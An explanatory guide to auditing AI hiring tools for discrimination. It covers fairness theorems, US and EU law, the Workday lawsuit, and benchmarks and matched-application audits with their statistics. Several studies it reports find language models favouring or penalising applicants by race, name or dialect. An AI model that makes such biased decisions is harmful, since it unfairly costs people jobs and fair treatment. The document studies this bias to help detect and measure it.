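A tool can pass the name-swap test and still disadvantage a group through other details. Hardt and colleagues warn that the remaining information often reveals the protected characteristic. Derek Mobley, a Black applicant who is suing the software company Workday, lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, on his résumé. The plaintiffs argue that this could have indicated his race, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. Changing only his name would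 leave the college on the résumé.

Impact ratios can reveal a disparity of this kind, but not its cause. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) reports these ratios for about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells Match Score, the hiring system that performed best in their comparison. They removed names and other personal details from the résumés, had each model score the candidates, and counted a candidate as selected if the score was above that model's median.

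GPT-4o selected women and men almost equally often, with an impact ratio of 0.997. Among racial groups, it selected 76.6 per cent of Asian candidates and 59.3 per cent of Native American candidates, a ratio of 0.774. Match Score's lowest ratio for race was 0.957. When the researchers grouped candidates by both race and sex, every LLM had a ratio below 0.8 for at least one group.

GPT-4o did not receive the names, so these figures do not show that it treated identical candidates differently. The groups may have differed in experience, or the model may have given weight to details that are more common in one group. The margin of error on its ratio for race was 0.071, so the true ratio could be above or below 0.8.

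The study also reports that Match Score was more accurate, but it counted candidates as successful if they had reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a job. If recruiters had unfairly rejected some candidates, the data would count those rejections as correct, and a model trained on similar hiring data could score well by reproducing the recruiters' bias. Equalized odds would have the same weakness if it were measured against these outcomes.

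### Why a tool cannot meet every standard

The accurate tool in the example satisfied both equalized odds and calibration. Real tools make mistakes, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved that imperfect tools generally cannot satisfy both. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal shares of qualified people.

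The 60-and-40 example shows why. Let y be the average score of qualified applicants and x the average score of unqualified ones, the same in both groups. If the tool is calibrated, a group's average score must equal its share of qualified people, so

0.6y + 0.4x = 0.6

0.4y + 0.6x = 0.4

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If both groups had the same share of qualified people, the two equations would be identical and other solutions would exist. The tool could then give everyone the same score, which would meet all three conditions but be useless for hiring.

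Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' shares are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, so a human recruiter faces the same limit.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a related result for yes-or-no decisions. It uses predictive parity, the requirement that the people a tool selects are equally likely to be qualified in both groups. In terms of hiring, the formula is

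FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

where p is the share of the group that is qualified, and PPV is the share of selected people who are qualified. FPR is the share of unqualified people whom the tool selects, and FNR is the share of qualified people whom it rejects.

Suppose a more realistic tool finds 80 per cent of the qualified people in each group, and 80 per cent of the people it selects from each group are qualified. The formula then gives an FPR of 30 per cent for the first group and 13 per cent for the second. An unqualified applicant in the first group is therefore more than twice as likely to be selected as one in the second, and removing this difference would make at least one of the other two rates unequal. The conflict disappears if the groups have equal shares of qualified people, or if the tool never selects anyone unqualified, which makes both FPRs zero.

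The result helped explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County in Florida and showed that the two findings were compatible. Because 51 per cent of the Black defendants and 39 per cent of the White defendants had reoffended, a tool that met Northpointe's standard could not also meet ProPublica's.

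Neither theorem shows which standard is right. Equalized odds protects qualified applicants from having a worse chance because of their group, while calibration protects employers from misreading scores. The theorems also don't justify failing the name-swap test, because a tool that ignores names passes it whatever the groups' qualifications and however many mistakes the tool makes.

### When a group difference matters

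The name-swap test assumes that a person's group should make no difference to the decision. Wang and colleagues argue that fairness sometimes requires a model to recognise differences between groups, an ability they call difference awareness. In the United States, for example, the compulsory military draft has applied to men but not women, and a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. A model that treats all groups alike will answer questions about such cases incorrectly.

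They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. They used two measures:

- difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction
- contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + unwarranted distinctions)

If a model made 600 correct distinctions out of a possible 1,000 and 200 unwarranted ones, it would score 0.60 and 0.75.

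Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o had near-perfect scores on two established fairness tests but seldom exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. Instructions to avoid bias usually reduced difference awareness. For example, when told to be fair, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither sex was.

Some of the questions have factual or legal answers, but others depend on contested values. One set asks whether more should be done to increase the representation of Black or White Americans in various occupations, and a model is marked correct for favouring an underrepresented group. Someone who opposes affirmative action would dispute the answer key. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users may hold different values, and recommend against averaging the eight scores.

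For hiring, the main objection is that a tool would break the norm of equal treatment if it preferred one of two otherwise identical applicants because her group was underrepresented. Wang and colleagues also warn that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination and makes group differences seem fixed. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to make more unwarranted distinctions.

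Difference awareness therefore gives an auditor a reason to allow specific exceptions to the name-swap test, such as for a religious post or an adjustment for a disabled applicant, but no reason to abandon the test for ordinary hiring.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that the failures come from replacing a hard question with an easier one, a mental shortcut that psychologists describe in people. A model may check whether it is treating everyone alike instead of whether a difference matters in the case at hand. If so, an answer that looks fair could be the result of a cognitive bias.

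They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on the four value-based question sets. Their method is to ask the model first whether the case justifies different treatment, and then for a decision. This produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. When they switched off the network units most closely linked to each principle, difference awareness fell by 17 per cent on average and correct equal treatment by 35 per cent. The units linked to equal treatment were also more active when the model answered in the usual way.

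This is good evidence that the models can recognise differences they often overlook. It is weaker evidence for the shortcut, because a prompt that raises the possibility of different treatment might lead any model to recommend it more often. Correcting the model's answer to the first question also didn't always improve its final decision, and sometimes made it worse.

### Which standard the law applies

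US employment law applies the standards of disparate treatment and disparate impact. The name-swap test is close to a test for disparate treatment, while a claim of disparate impact starts from a difference in selection rates. If a practice selects disproportionately few people from one group, the employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the employer can lose if it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that does less harm.

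In the 60-and-40 example, the employer would need to explain the ratio of 0.67, and could answer that the tool selects only qualified people. Selecting 50 from each group would be legally riskier, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the results of employment tests, or use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race or sex. An auditor in the United States therefore has reason both to run the name-swap test and to calculate impact ratios for real applicants, since either can reveal a legal problem that the other misses.

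Federal agencies have retreated from disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against agencies' use of it, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission published guidance on measuring the impact of hiring software but later deleted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). However, an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and applicants can still sue.

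Mobley's case against Workday is the most prominent example. He sued in 2023, after more than 100 rejections by companies that used Workday's software. He argues that Workday, though not the employer, acted as the employers' agent. In July 2024 the court rejected his claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed his claim of disparate impact, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) let applicants over 40 join a collective action, and said the critical issue was whether the system has a disparate impact on them.

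As of December 2026, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. In July the judge refused to let the company immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent wider classes of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027.

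These standards can be hard to apply to a real system, as Workday's arguments, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), show. The company says that each customer decides which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people in the collective. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained do not include it. Without each applicant's age, nobody can calculate an impact ratio for older workers.

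New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring decisions to have an independent auditor examine it every year. They must also publish impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply. Penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day, but a state audit in December 2025 found weaknesses in enforcement, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Mills also reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

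The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. It requires developers to assess whether the systems comply with it before selling them, examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and monitor the systems in use. It does not prescribe an impact ratio or any other formula. The EU's older equality laws still apply and forbid direct and indirect discrimination, which roughly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact. The AI Act's duties for recruitment systems were originally due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

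## Designing test cases that isolate the group signal

If the two versions of an application in a name-swap test differ in anything besides the group signal, the auditor cannot tell what changed the decision. The test may also miss a bias that another signal would expose if developers have trained the model to be careful with the signal being tested.

Many researchers avoid applications altogether and put short questions about stereotypes to the model, which is cheaper.

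### Questions about stereotypes

*BBQ* (2021), short for Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, is one of the best-known sets of test cases. Its questions cover nine social characteristics, including age, race and religion. Suppose that in a passage, a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old came to a help desk, and the question is which of them had trouble using a phone. The model can name either person or answer "unknown".

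The ambiguous version ends there, so "unknown" is the correct answer, and naming the older person suggests that the model relied on a stereotype. The disambiguated version adds a sentence that answers the question, such as one saying that the younger person could not unlock the screen. If the model still names the older person, it seems to have given the stereotype more weight than the stated facts.

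The bias score compares the answers that fit the stereotype with those that go against it:

score = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype / all answers except "unknown") − 1

It is 1 if every such answer fits the stereotype, −1 if none does, and 0 if they divide evenly. For ambiguous questions, where every answer except "unknown" is wrong, the researchers also scale the score by the share of wrong answers:

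ambiguous score = (1 − accuracy) × score

Suppose a model answers 200 ambiguous questions. It correctly replies "unknown" to 160, gives the stereotyped answer to 30 and the opposite answer to 10. The unscaled score uses only the 40 answers other than "unknown", so it is 2 × 30/40 − 1 = 0.5. Multiplying this by the error rate of 20 per cent gives an ambiguous score of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Dividing by all 200 questions instead of the 40 would give an unscaled score of −0.7, which would wrongly suggest that the model strongly avoided stereotypes.

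Consider a test with 200 disambiguated questions, in half of which the facts support the stereotype. A model that answers every question correctly has a bias score of 0. If a model instead answers "unknown" to 20 questions and 99 of its other 180 answers fit the stereotype, its score is 2 × 99/180 − 1 = 0.10.

The scaling lets a model do well on ambiguous questions by declining to guess. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 chose the equivalent of "unknown" for 98 per cent of these questions. Its score on them could not have exceeded 0.02, even if every remaining answer had fitted a stereotype.

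A low score on *BBQ* is weak evidence about hiring, because a model can't decline to guess when an employer requires a yes or no. The questions also mention groups openly, and they have been public since 2021, so later models may have been trained on them. *BBQ* warns against treating a low score as proof that a model is unbiased.

### Associations and decisions

Psychologists have a similar problem with people, who may reject a stereotype when asked about it and still act on it. The Implicit Association Test is meant to avoid this problem by measuring how quickly people pair words with groups. Bai and colleagues adapted it for LLMs without the timing. They give the model a list of words in random order and instruct it to write one of two group words, such as "girl" or "boy", after each.

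They score the result as

bias = N(a, A) / [N(a, A) + N(a, B)] + N(b, B) / [N(b, A) + N(b, B)] − 1

where a and b are the two group words, A and B are the sets of words stereotypically linked to them, and N(a, A) is the number of words from set A that the model paired with a. A score of 1 means that the model followed the stereotype completely, and 0 means that it showed no preference.

In one reply, GPT-4 assigned "girl" to five of seven humanities words and two of seven science words, and "boy" to the rest. The bias score for that reply was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another reply, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", for a score of 1.

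The researchers tested eight models in the spring of 2024: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and four open models based on Llama. They used 33,600 prompts covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models showed biased associations for 19 of the 21, all except those for Asian and Hispanic names. Bias was strongest for race, and larger models tended to be more biased than smaller ones.

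A second task, the relative decision test, checks whether the associations also appear in the model's choices. The model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns each of them one of two roles. In one case, GPT-4 described a married couple called Julia and Ben, then had to choose who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The score is the share of choices that go against the disadvantaged group, so 0.5 is neutral.

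The models again showed significant bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though it was weaker than in the word task. The exceptions this time were Buddhism and body weight. GPT-4 tended to recommend people with Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arabic names for lower-status jobs and people with White names for higher-status ones. But the models favoured gay candidates, so not every bias ran against the disadvantaged group. Some models refused to answer, but only in the decision task, where about 20 per cent of replies were refusals. When the researchers had GPT-4 check its own choices for bias, it mostly failed to find any.

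The weakest part of the study is the link between GPT-4's associations and its decisions. Bai and colleagues measured this link by having GPT-4 do both tasks in one prompt. A one-unit rise in the association score, from no preference to a complete stereotype, multiplied the odds of a discriminatory choice by about 2.7. But GPT-4 had just written out its associations when it made the choice, so part of the link may come from the influence of its earlier answer, an effect much like anchoring. The researchers also acknowledge that the decisions closely mirror the word task, which may make them less like decisions in ordinary use.

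The relative test also forces the model to give each person a different role without any real qualifications to base the choice on. When GPT-4 judged one person at a time, it approved favourable assignments at similar rates for disadvantaged groups (97 per cent) and other groups (93 per cent). But it approved unfavourable ones for 85 per cent of the disadvantaged groups and 59 per cent of the others. This version of the test therefore showed little bias in favourable outcomes, such as being given an interview.

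In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and six other models on job applications in the same spring. The models generally scored Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than otherwise identical White applicants. A model can therefore link Black names with lower-status jobs when it has to assign two roles, yet not score a Black applicant lower for a particular job. Bai and colleagues recommend their word test as a first sign of where to look for problems.

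### Building a matched-application audit

The matched-application audit comes from field experiments on employers. The 50 per cent difference in callbacks that Bertrand and Mullainathan found in 2004 was a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, because only about 6.5 per cent of applications with Black-sounding names got a callback. According to Gao and colleagues, Kline, Rose and Walters's gap was 1.6 points when comparing applications for similar jobs at the same employer. These are the usual human baselines for an LLM, but the same gap in points is a smaller relative difference when callbacks are more common. If 60 per cent of applicants got a callback, an extra 3.2 points would be a difference of only about 5 per cent.

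If an LLM keeps no memory between prompts, an auditor can submit the same application under every name and observe each decision. Economists who run field experiments on hiring can't do this, because an employer who received two identical résumés under different names would become suspicious. They instead compare averages over résumés that differ.

The auditor begins with the base profiles, which can be real or invented. Gaebler and colleagues used a public records request to obtain applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview, which they transcribed. Gao and colleagues invented applicants and gave them schools and past employers that suited each job's location and industry.

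Real applications contain the kind of detail that an employer's tool would read, but that detail may contradict the name a researcher substitutes. For example, a résumé given a man's name might mention a husband or a women's college. Gaebler's team therefore removed names, titles, pronouns, colleges and references to family or ethnicity, then randomly assigned each applicant one of three large Texas universities. Replacing the colleges makes the comparison cleaner, but it also removes a signal that might matter in practice, like the historically Black college on Derek Mobley's résumé.

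A simple statistical model could still predict the applicants' race and gender quite accurately after the obvious signs were removed from the applications. This does not invalidate the audit, because the remaining clues are the same in every version of an application.

Including borderline applicants also helps. If every applicant is obviously excellent or hopeless, a small bias will never change a decision, and the tool will appear fair.

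Next the auditor chooses the group signal, most often a name. One name per group is too few, because a model may respond to something peculiar to that name. Gaebler's team started from 100,000 names in North Carolina's voter records and kept the 20 pairs of first and last names that most strongly indicated each combination of race and gender. They then ran a manipulation check, which tests whether the signal works, by showing the models the altered applications and asking for the applicant's race and gender instead of a hiring score. The answers matched the intended group more than 90 per cent of the time in most cases. Without this check, an auditor who finds no gap cannot tell whether the model treated the groups equally or failed to detect the signal.

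The third step is to pair every profile with every group, so that all groups have exactly the same qualifications. Gaebler's team made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, or 6,408 in all. An earlier audit found no detectable bias, but Gao and colleagues criticise it because its résumés differed in education, experience and skills, which made the effect of race hard to isolate.

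Crossing race with gender also keeps opposite biases from cancelling out. If a model selected Black women 4 percentage points less often than White women and Black men 4 percentage points more often than White men, the average gap between Black and White applicants would be zero. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) crosses three racial groups with two genders for this reason in its hiring, lending and medical triage test cases.

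The auditor then keeps the job description, instructions and settings identical for every version. Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses among likely words, to zero, and switched off the hidden reasoning that some newer models do before they answer. These settings simplify the comparison, but an audit is most informative when it uses the same prompt and settings as the employer's tool. A model may also recognise an artificial case as a test.

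An audit's results could depend on the prompt's wording, so the whole audit is worth repeating with other wordings. Gaebler's team had GPT-4 translate their instructions into a foreign language and back, which made changes such as "teacher" to "educator". Across four such rewordings, GPT-3.5's race and gender gaps changed only slightly. The pattern also persisted when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

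Finally, the auditor decides what kind of answer to request:

- A yes or no resembles the callback in the human experiments, and its meaning for the applicant is clear. It reveals little about each case, because most names never tip the decision.
- A score can reveal smaller differences, but some of them will not affect who gets an interview. The cut-off matters too. Among Gaebler's real applicants, GPT-3.5 gave the top score of 5 more often to Black and Hispanic people than to White people, but White people more often received at least a 4. The estimates were imprecise, but an auditor who picked the cut-off after seeing the scores could choose which group appeared to be favoured.
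- A ranking suits a tool that draws up a shortlist. It requires applicants who differ in other ways, or near-identical copies side by side, which makes the purpose of the test easy to spot.

The response format can change the measured gap, so the safest format is the one the employer uses. Morla and colleagues ask the model for both a decision and a score, because it could score groups differently and still select them at the same rate.

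### Names, labels and other signals

Names are a realistic way to signal race and gender, since nearly every application has one. But Morla and colleagues warn that names also suggest social class and may differ in familiarity. When they checked how models interpreted the names they used, the models identified the intended race almost perfectly, but the class they inferred varied with race. A gap in decisions between two sets of names therefore reflects everything the names suggest. An auditor can reduce this problem by choosing names of similar apparent class, but cannot remove it.

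An explicit label, such as a line stating that the applicant is a Black man, changes only one fact. It is also the practical choice for characteristics that a name barely reveals. Morla's team left out age because they would have had to state it in the profile, which is a different kind of test from a name swap. But few applicants describe their race this way, and a model may show less bias when race is mentioned openly. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that earlier studies found less bias when a prompt stated a person's group than when it only implied it.

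Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four demographic signals in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They used 14.8 million prompts in which a user asked for health, salary or legal advice that should not depend on race or gender. They also had the models guess the user's race, with "unknown" as an option. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" when the prompt signalled that the user was Black.

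| Signal | Form in the prompt | Identified as Black | What else it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | A note giving the user's race and gender | 99% | Very little |
| First name | A note giving a name such as Tyrone | 9–36%, depending on the list of names | Apparent class, familiarity |
| Dialect | The request in African American English | 10% | Grammar, vocabulary, formality |
| Earlier conversation | Messages once written by a Black user | Under 2% | Topic, length, style |

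The low figures for names are far below Gaebler's 90 per cent. Gaebler's applications also included surnames chosen to be distinctive, and GPT-5.2 tends to answer "unknown" when it has little evidence. A first name alone may be too weak a signal for an audit.

Tonneau and colleagues found that the type of signal, such as a name or dialect, affected the model's answers more than the group it signalled. They measured how each signal shifted the model's answer to each question, compared with no signal. The shifts for Black and White users had an average correlation of 0.98 when the type of signal was the same, while the shifts for the same group under different types of signal had an average correlation of 0.66. The shifts from names and labels were fairly similar (0.84), while those from dialect correlated least with the others (0.49).

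Changing the signal could even change which group appeared to have the advantage. In eight of the study's nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two signals gave significantly different results in opposite directions for race. In about a third of cases, an auditor who used only one signal would have disagreed with the direction most signals indicated. The study tested requests for advice, and job applications might give more consistent results, but dialect has produced a similar conflict in judgments about hiring.

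### What dialect can reveal

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts the matched-guise technique from linguistics, in which people hear recordings in two dialects or languages and judge the speakers. The researchers gave models 2,019 tweets in African American English and translations of them into standard American English. The prompt did not mention race. It began a sentence such as "a person who says this tends to be", and the researchers compared the probabilities that the model assigned to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy" after each version. Because real speakers of two dialects often write about different things, they also tested tweets whose meanings were unrelated across the two dialects, and the results were similar.

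The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that the models linked most strongly to African American English were more negative than any stereotype of African Americans recorded in a series of surveys since 1933. When they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 openly about African Americans, the strongest associations were all positive.

Training with human feedback seems to have widened this difference. GPT-3 did not have such training, but its successor GPT-3.5 did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of their open associations rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while that of their associations with dialect hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers knew about open racism and trained against it, but did not include examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites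 evidence that training can worsen dialect bias, because the reward models that developers use to grade replies tend to prefer standard English.

Dialect affected the models' simulated decisions as well as their choice of adjectives. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said or written, they convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7 per cent of cases for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English. These rates do not predict the outcomes of real trials, which would have other evidence.

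Later models have the same tendency. In early 2026, Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. When biographies differed only in the person's name, the models judged people with Black names hireable 3.1 percentage points more often than people with White names. When short introductions had the same content but differed in dialect, the models judged the writers hireable 30.5 points less often if the text was in African American English. Each gap had the same direction in all 19 models. An audit based on names alone would have suggested a slight preference for Black applicants.

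The size of the dialect gap is somewhat uncertain. Törnberg measured it with 15 pairs of introductions, produced by systematically applying a list of dialect features, so they may contain more of these features than a typical cover letter. The names and the dialect also appeared in different texts. But 14 of the 19 models had a statistically significant gap, and these differences don't easily explain a gap this large.

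Two later papers cast doubt on the other half of the 2024 result, that openly stating the group hides the bias. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), every model tested had negative associations with African Americans even when the prompt stated race. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three newer models rate each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated tweets in African American English less favourably, and naming the dialect in the prompt made the gap larger.

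The labels in these studies differ, which may explain part of the disagreement. Hofmann's team asked about African Americans without showing any text in the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect rather than a race, and also showed the text. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a label will make a model either more or less careful.

A model can respond to dialect without guessing the user's race. OLMo-2, one of three models in Tonneau and colleagues' study, never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two. It may have been responding to sentence length, vocabulary or informality. Hofmann's team found that a similar explanation, a general bias against dialects or non-standard spelling, could not account for their results, but they used older models and a different task.

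This makes dialect a poor substitute for a name when an auditor wants to isolate race. But it also gives auditors a reason to test both names and dialect when they want to know whether an employer's tool that reads cover letters or interview transcripts harms Black applicants. If the tool marks down African American English, Black applicants will lose more interviews than others whether or not the model infers their race.

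## Calculating the group gap and its uncertainty

Once the model has answered every version of every application, the auditor can easily calculate the difference between two groups. It is harder to show that the difference is not due to chance, or that an audit which found no difference could have detected one.

### From paired decisions to a gap

GPT-3.5-turbo's answers in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues can serve as an example. Let b be the 953 pairs in which only the applicant with the White-sounding name got an interview, c the 443 in which only the applicant with the Black-sounding name did, and n the total of 24,024 pairs. Then

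gap = (b − c) / n = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

In the other 22,628 pairs, both applicants got the same answer. These pairs add equally to both groups' interview rates, so they cannot create a gap, and McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no data, leaves them out. If names had no systematic effect, each of the 1,396 split pairs would be equally likely to favour either applicant. About 698 would favour the White-sounding name, and in 95 per cent of audits the count would fall within about 37 of that number. In this audit, the count was 255 above the expected 698.

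The test statistic includes a small correction because the counts are whole numbers:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

By chance alone, this statistic would exceed 3.84 in only 5 per cent of audits, so a value of 186 practically rules chance out. The statistic does not measure the size of the bias. If the same 1,396 split pairs had come from an audit ten times as big, it would still be 186, but the gap would be just 0.21 percentage points.

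The size of the gap also depends on whether we compare acceptance or rejection rates. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91 per cent of applicants overall. It rejected about 10 per cent of applicants with Black-sounding names and 8 per cent of those with White-sounding names, so it rejected the first group about a quarter more often. But the impact ratio, which compares acceptance rates, is about 0.98, far above the four-fifths threshold.

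### Pairs from the same job posting

Gao's team used each of 6,006 job postings four times, with a new pair of applicants each time. If something in a posting makes the model more sensitive to names, the model may favor the same group in all four pairs. Those pairs then provide less information than four pairs from separate postings, and treating them as independent makes the result look too precise. In the extreme case, where the four pairs always gave identical results, the audit would provide only as much information as 6,006 pairs, and the margin of error would be twice the one calculated by assuming independence.

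One solution is a cluster bootstrap. Gao and colleagues drew 6,006 postings at random from the original list, allowing repeats, kept all four pairs from each, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the results, from 1.82 to 2.43 percentage points, is the 95 per cent confidence interval. Treating the pairs as independent gives the same interval to two decimal places, so clustering made almost no difference here, but an auditor has to check to know this.

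The gap is uncertain even if a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, because another sample of postings and applicants would produce a somewhat different one. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, make a similar point about insurers' algorithms, which always quote the same price for the same customer profile. Auditors usually analyse those prices with formulas that assume random error in each price. When Huang and Hooker corrected the formulas, some standard errors changed by a factor of up to 2.6, and the change could go in either direction.

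With this prompt and these entry-level postings, GPT-3.5-turbo selected applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.82 to 2.43. The interval does not account for how the gap might differ with another prompt or with senior jobs.

### Testing many models or groups

A test's p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real gap. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. An auditor who tests fourteen unbiased models at that threshold has about a 51 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. The same problem arises when an auditor tests one model on fourteen groups.

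The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 14, or about 0.0036. In Gao's audit, Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast had small gaps in favour of Black-sounding names, with p-values of 0.041 and 0.019. Neither gap remains significant after the correction, while GPT-3.5-turbo's easily does.

Bonferroni guards against even one false alarm, so it can miss real gaps. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead aims to keep false alarms to an average of at most 5 per cent of the reported findings. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with

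0.05 × i / number of tests

The auditor then finds the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold, and reports that result and all those ranked before it. Grok's p-value is the ninth smallest of the fourteen, with a threshold of 0.032, so this procedure would keep it. Gemini's is the tenth smallest and slightly above its threshold of 0.036. Two reasonable corrections therefore lead to different conclusions about Grok, so an auditor should choose one before seeing the results.

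### A gap in log-odds

Percentage points are hard to compare between decisions that have very different approval rates. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, measured group gaps in log-odds instead. The odds of a yes are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Their discrimination score is

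score = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

where p₁ is the probability of a yes for the group in question and p₀ is the probability for a reference group. A score of zero means no difference, and a positive score favours the group in question.

The researchers used a language model to write 70 scenarios with a yes-or-no decision, on matters such as loans and housing. They then varied the age, gender and race of the person in each scenario, and used a white 60-year-old man as the reference. Some scenarios lead to a yes much more readily than others, so they estimated the scores with a mixed-effects model, which in simplified form is

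log-odds of yes = overall level + group effects + adjustment for the scenario + remaining error

The group effects are the discrimination scores. The scenario adjustments account for scenarios that almost always produce a yes, so that their high rate of yes answers isn't mistaken for favouritism towards a group.

A discrimination score of +1.0 means that a group's odds of approval are about 2.72 times the reference group's. If the reference group's approval rate is 50 per cent, its odds are 1, and the other group's odds of 2.72 correspond to an approval rate of 73 per cent, a gap of 23 percentage points. If the reference group's rate is 95 per cent, its odds are 19, and the other group's odds of about 52 correspond to a rate of 98 per cent, a gap of 3 points. An auditor who reports a discrimination score should also report the approval rates, because applicants experience the gap in approvals.

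GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12-point gap in interviews corresponds to a log-odds difference of about 0.26. If names produced the same log-odds difference in a model that approved about half of its applicants, the gap would be roughly 6.5 percentage points.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. When the scenarios explicitly stated the person's characteristics, the model tended to favour women, non-binary people and non-white people, and to disfavour people over 60. Anthropic has replaced that model several times, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

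### When the answer changes in both directions

The flip rate is the share of matched cases in which changing the group signal changes the decision. For GPT-3.5-turbo it was 1,396 / 24,024, or 5.8 per cent. GPT-oss-120b, another model in the same audit, had a flip rate of 11.7 per cent, but the flips were almost evenly balanced between the groups, so its gap was 0.16 percentage points and not significant.

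Some flips are unrelated to the name, because a model may give different answers to the same case. This variation is the model's noise floor. When Morla and colleagues submitted identical prompts repeatedly, Claude Haiku gave the same score only 35 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B still changed about 3 per cent of its scores at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, because small rounding differences in computation can affect the result. An auditor therefore has to measure the noise floor by repeating prompts, even at temperature zero.

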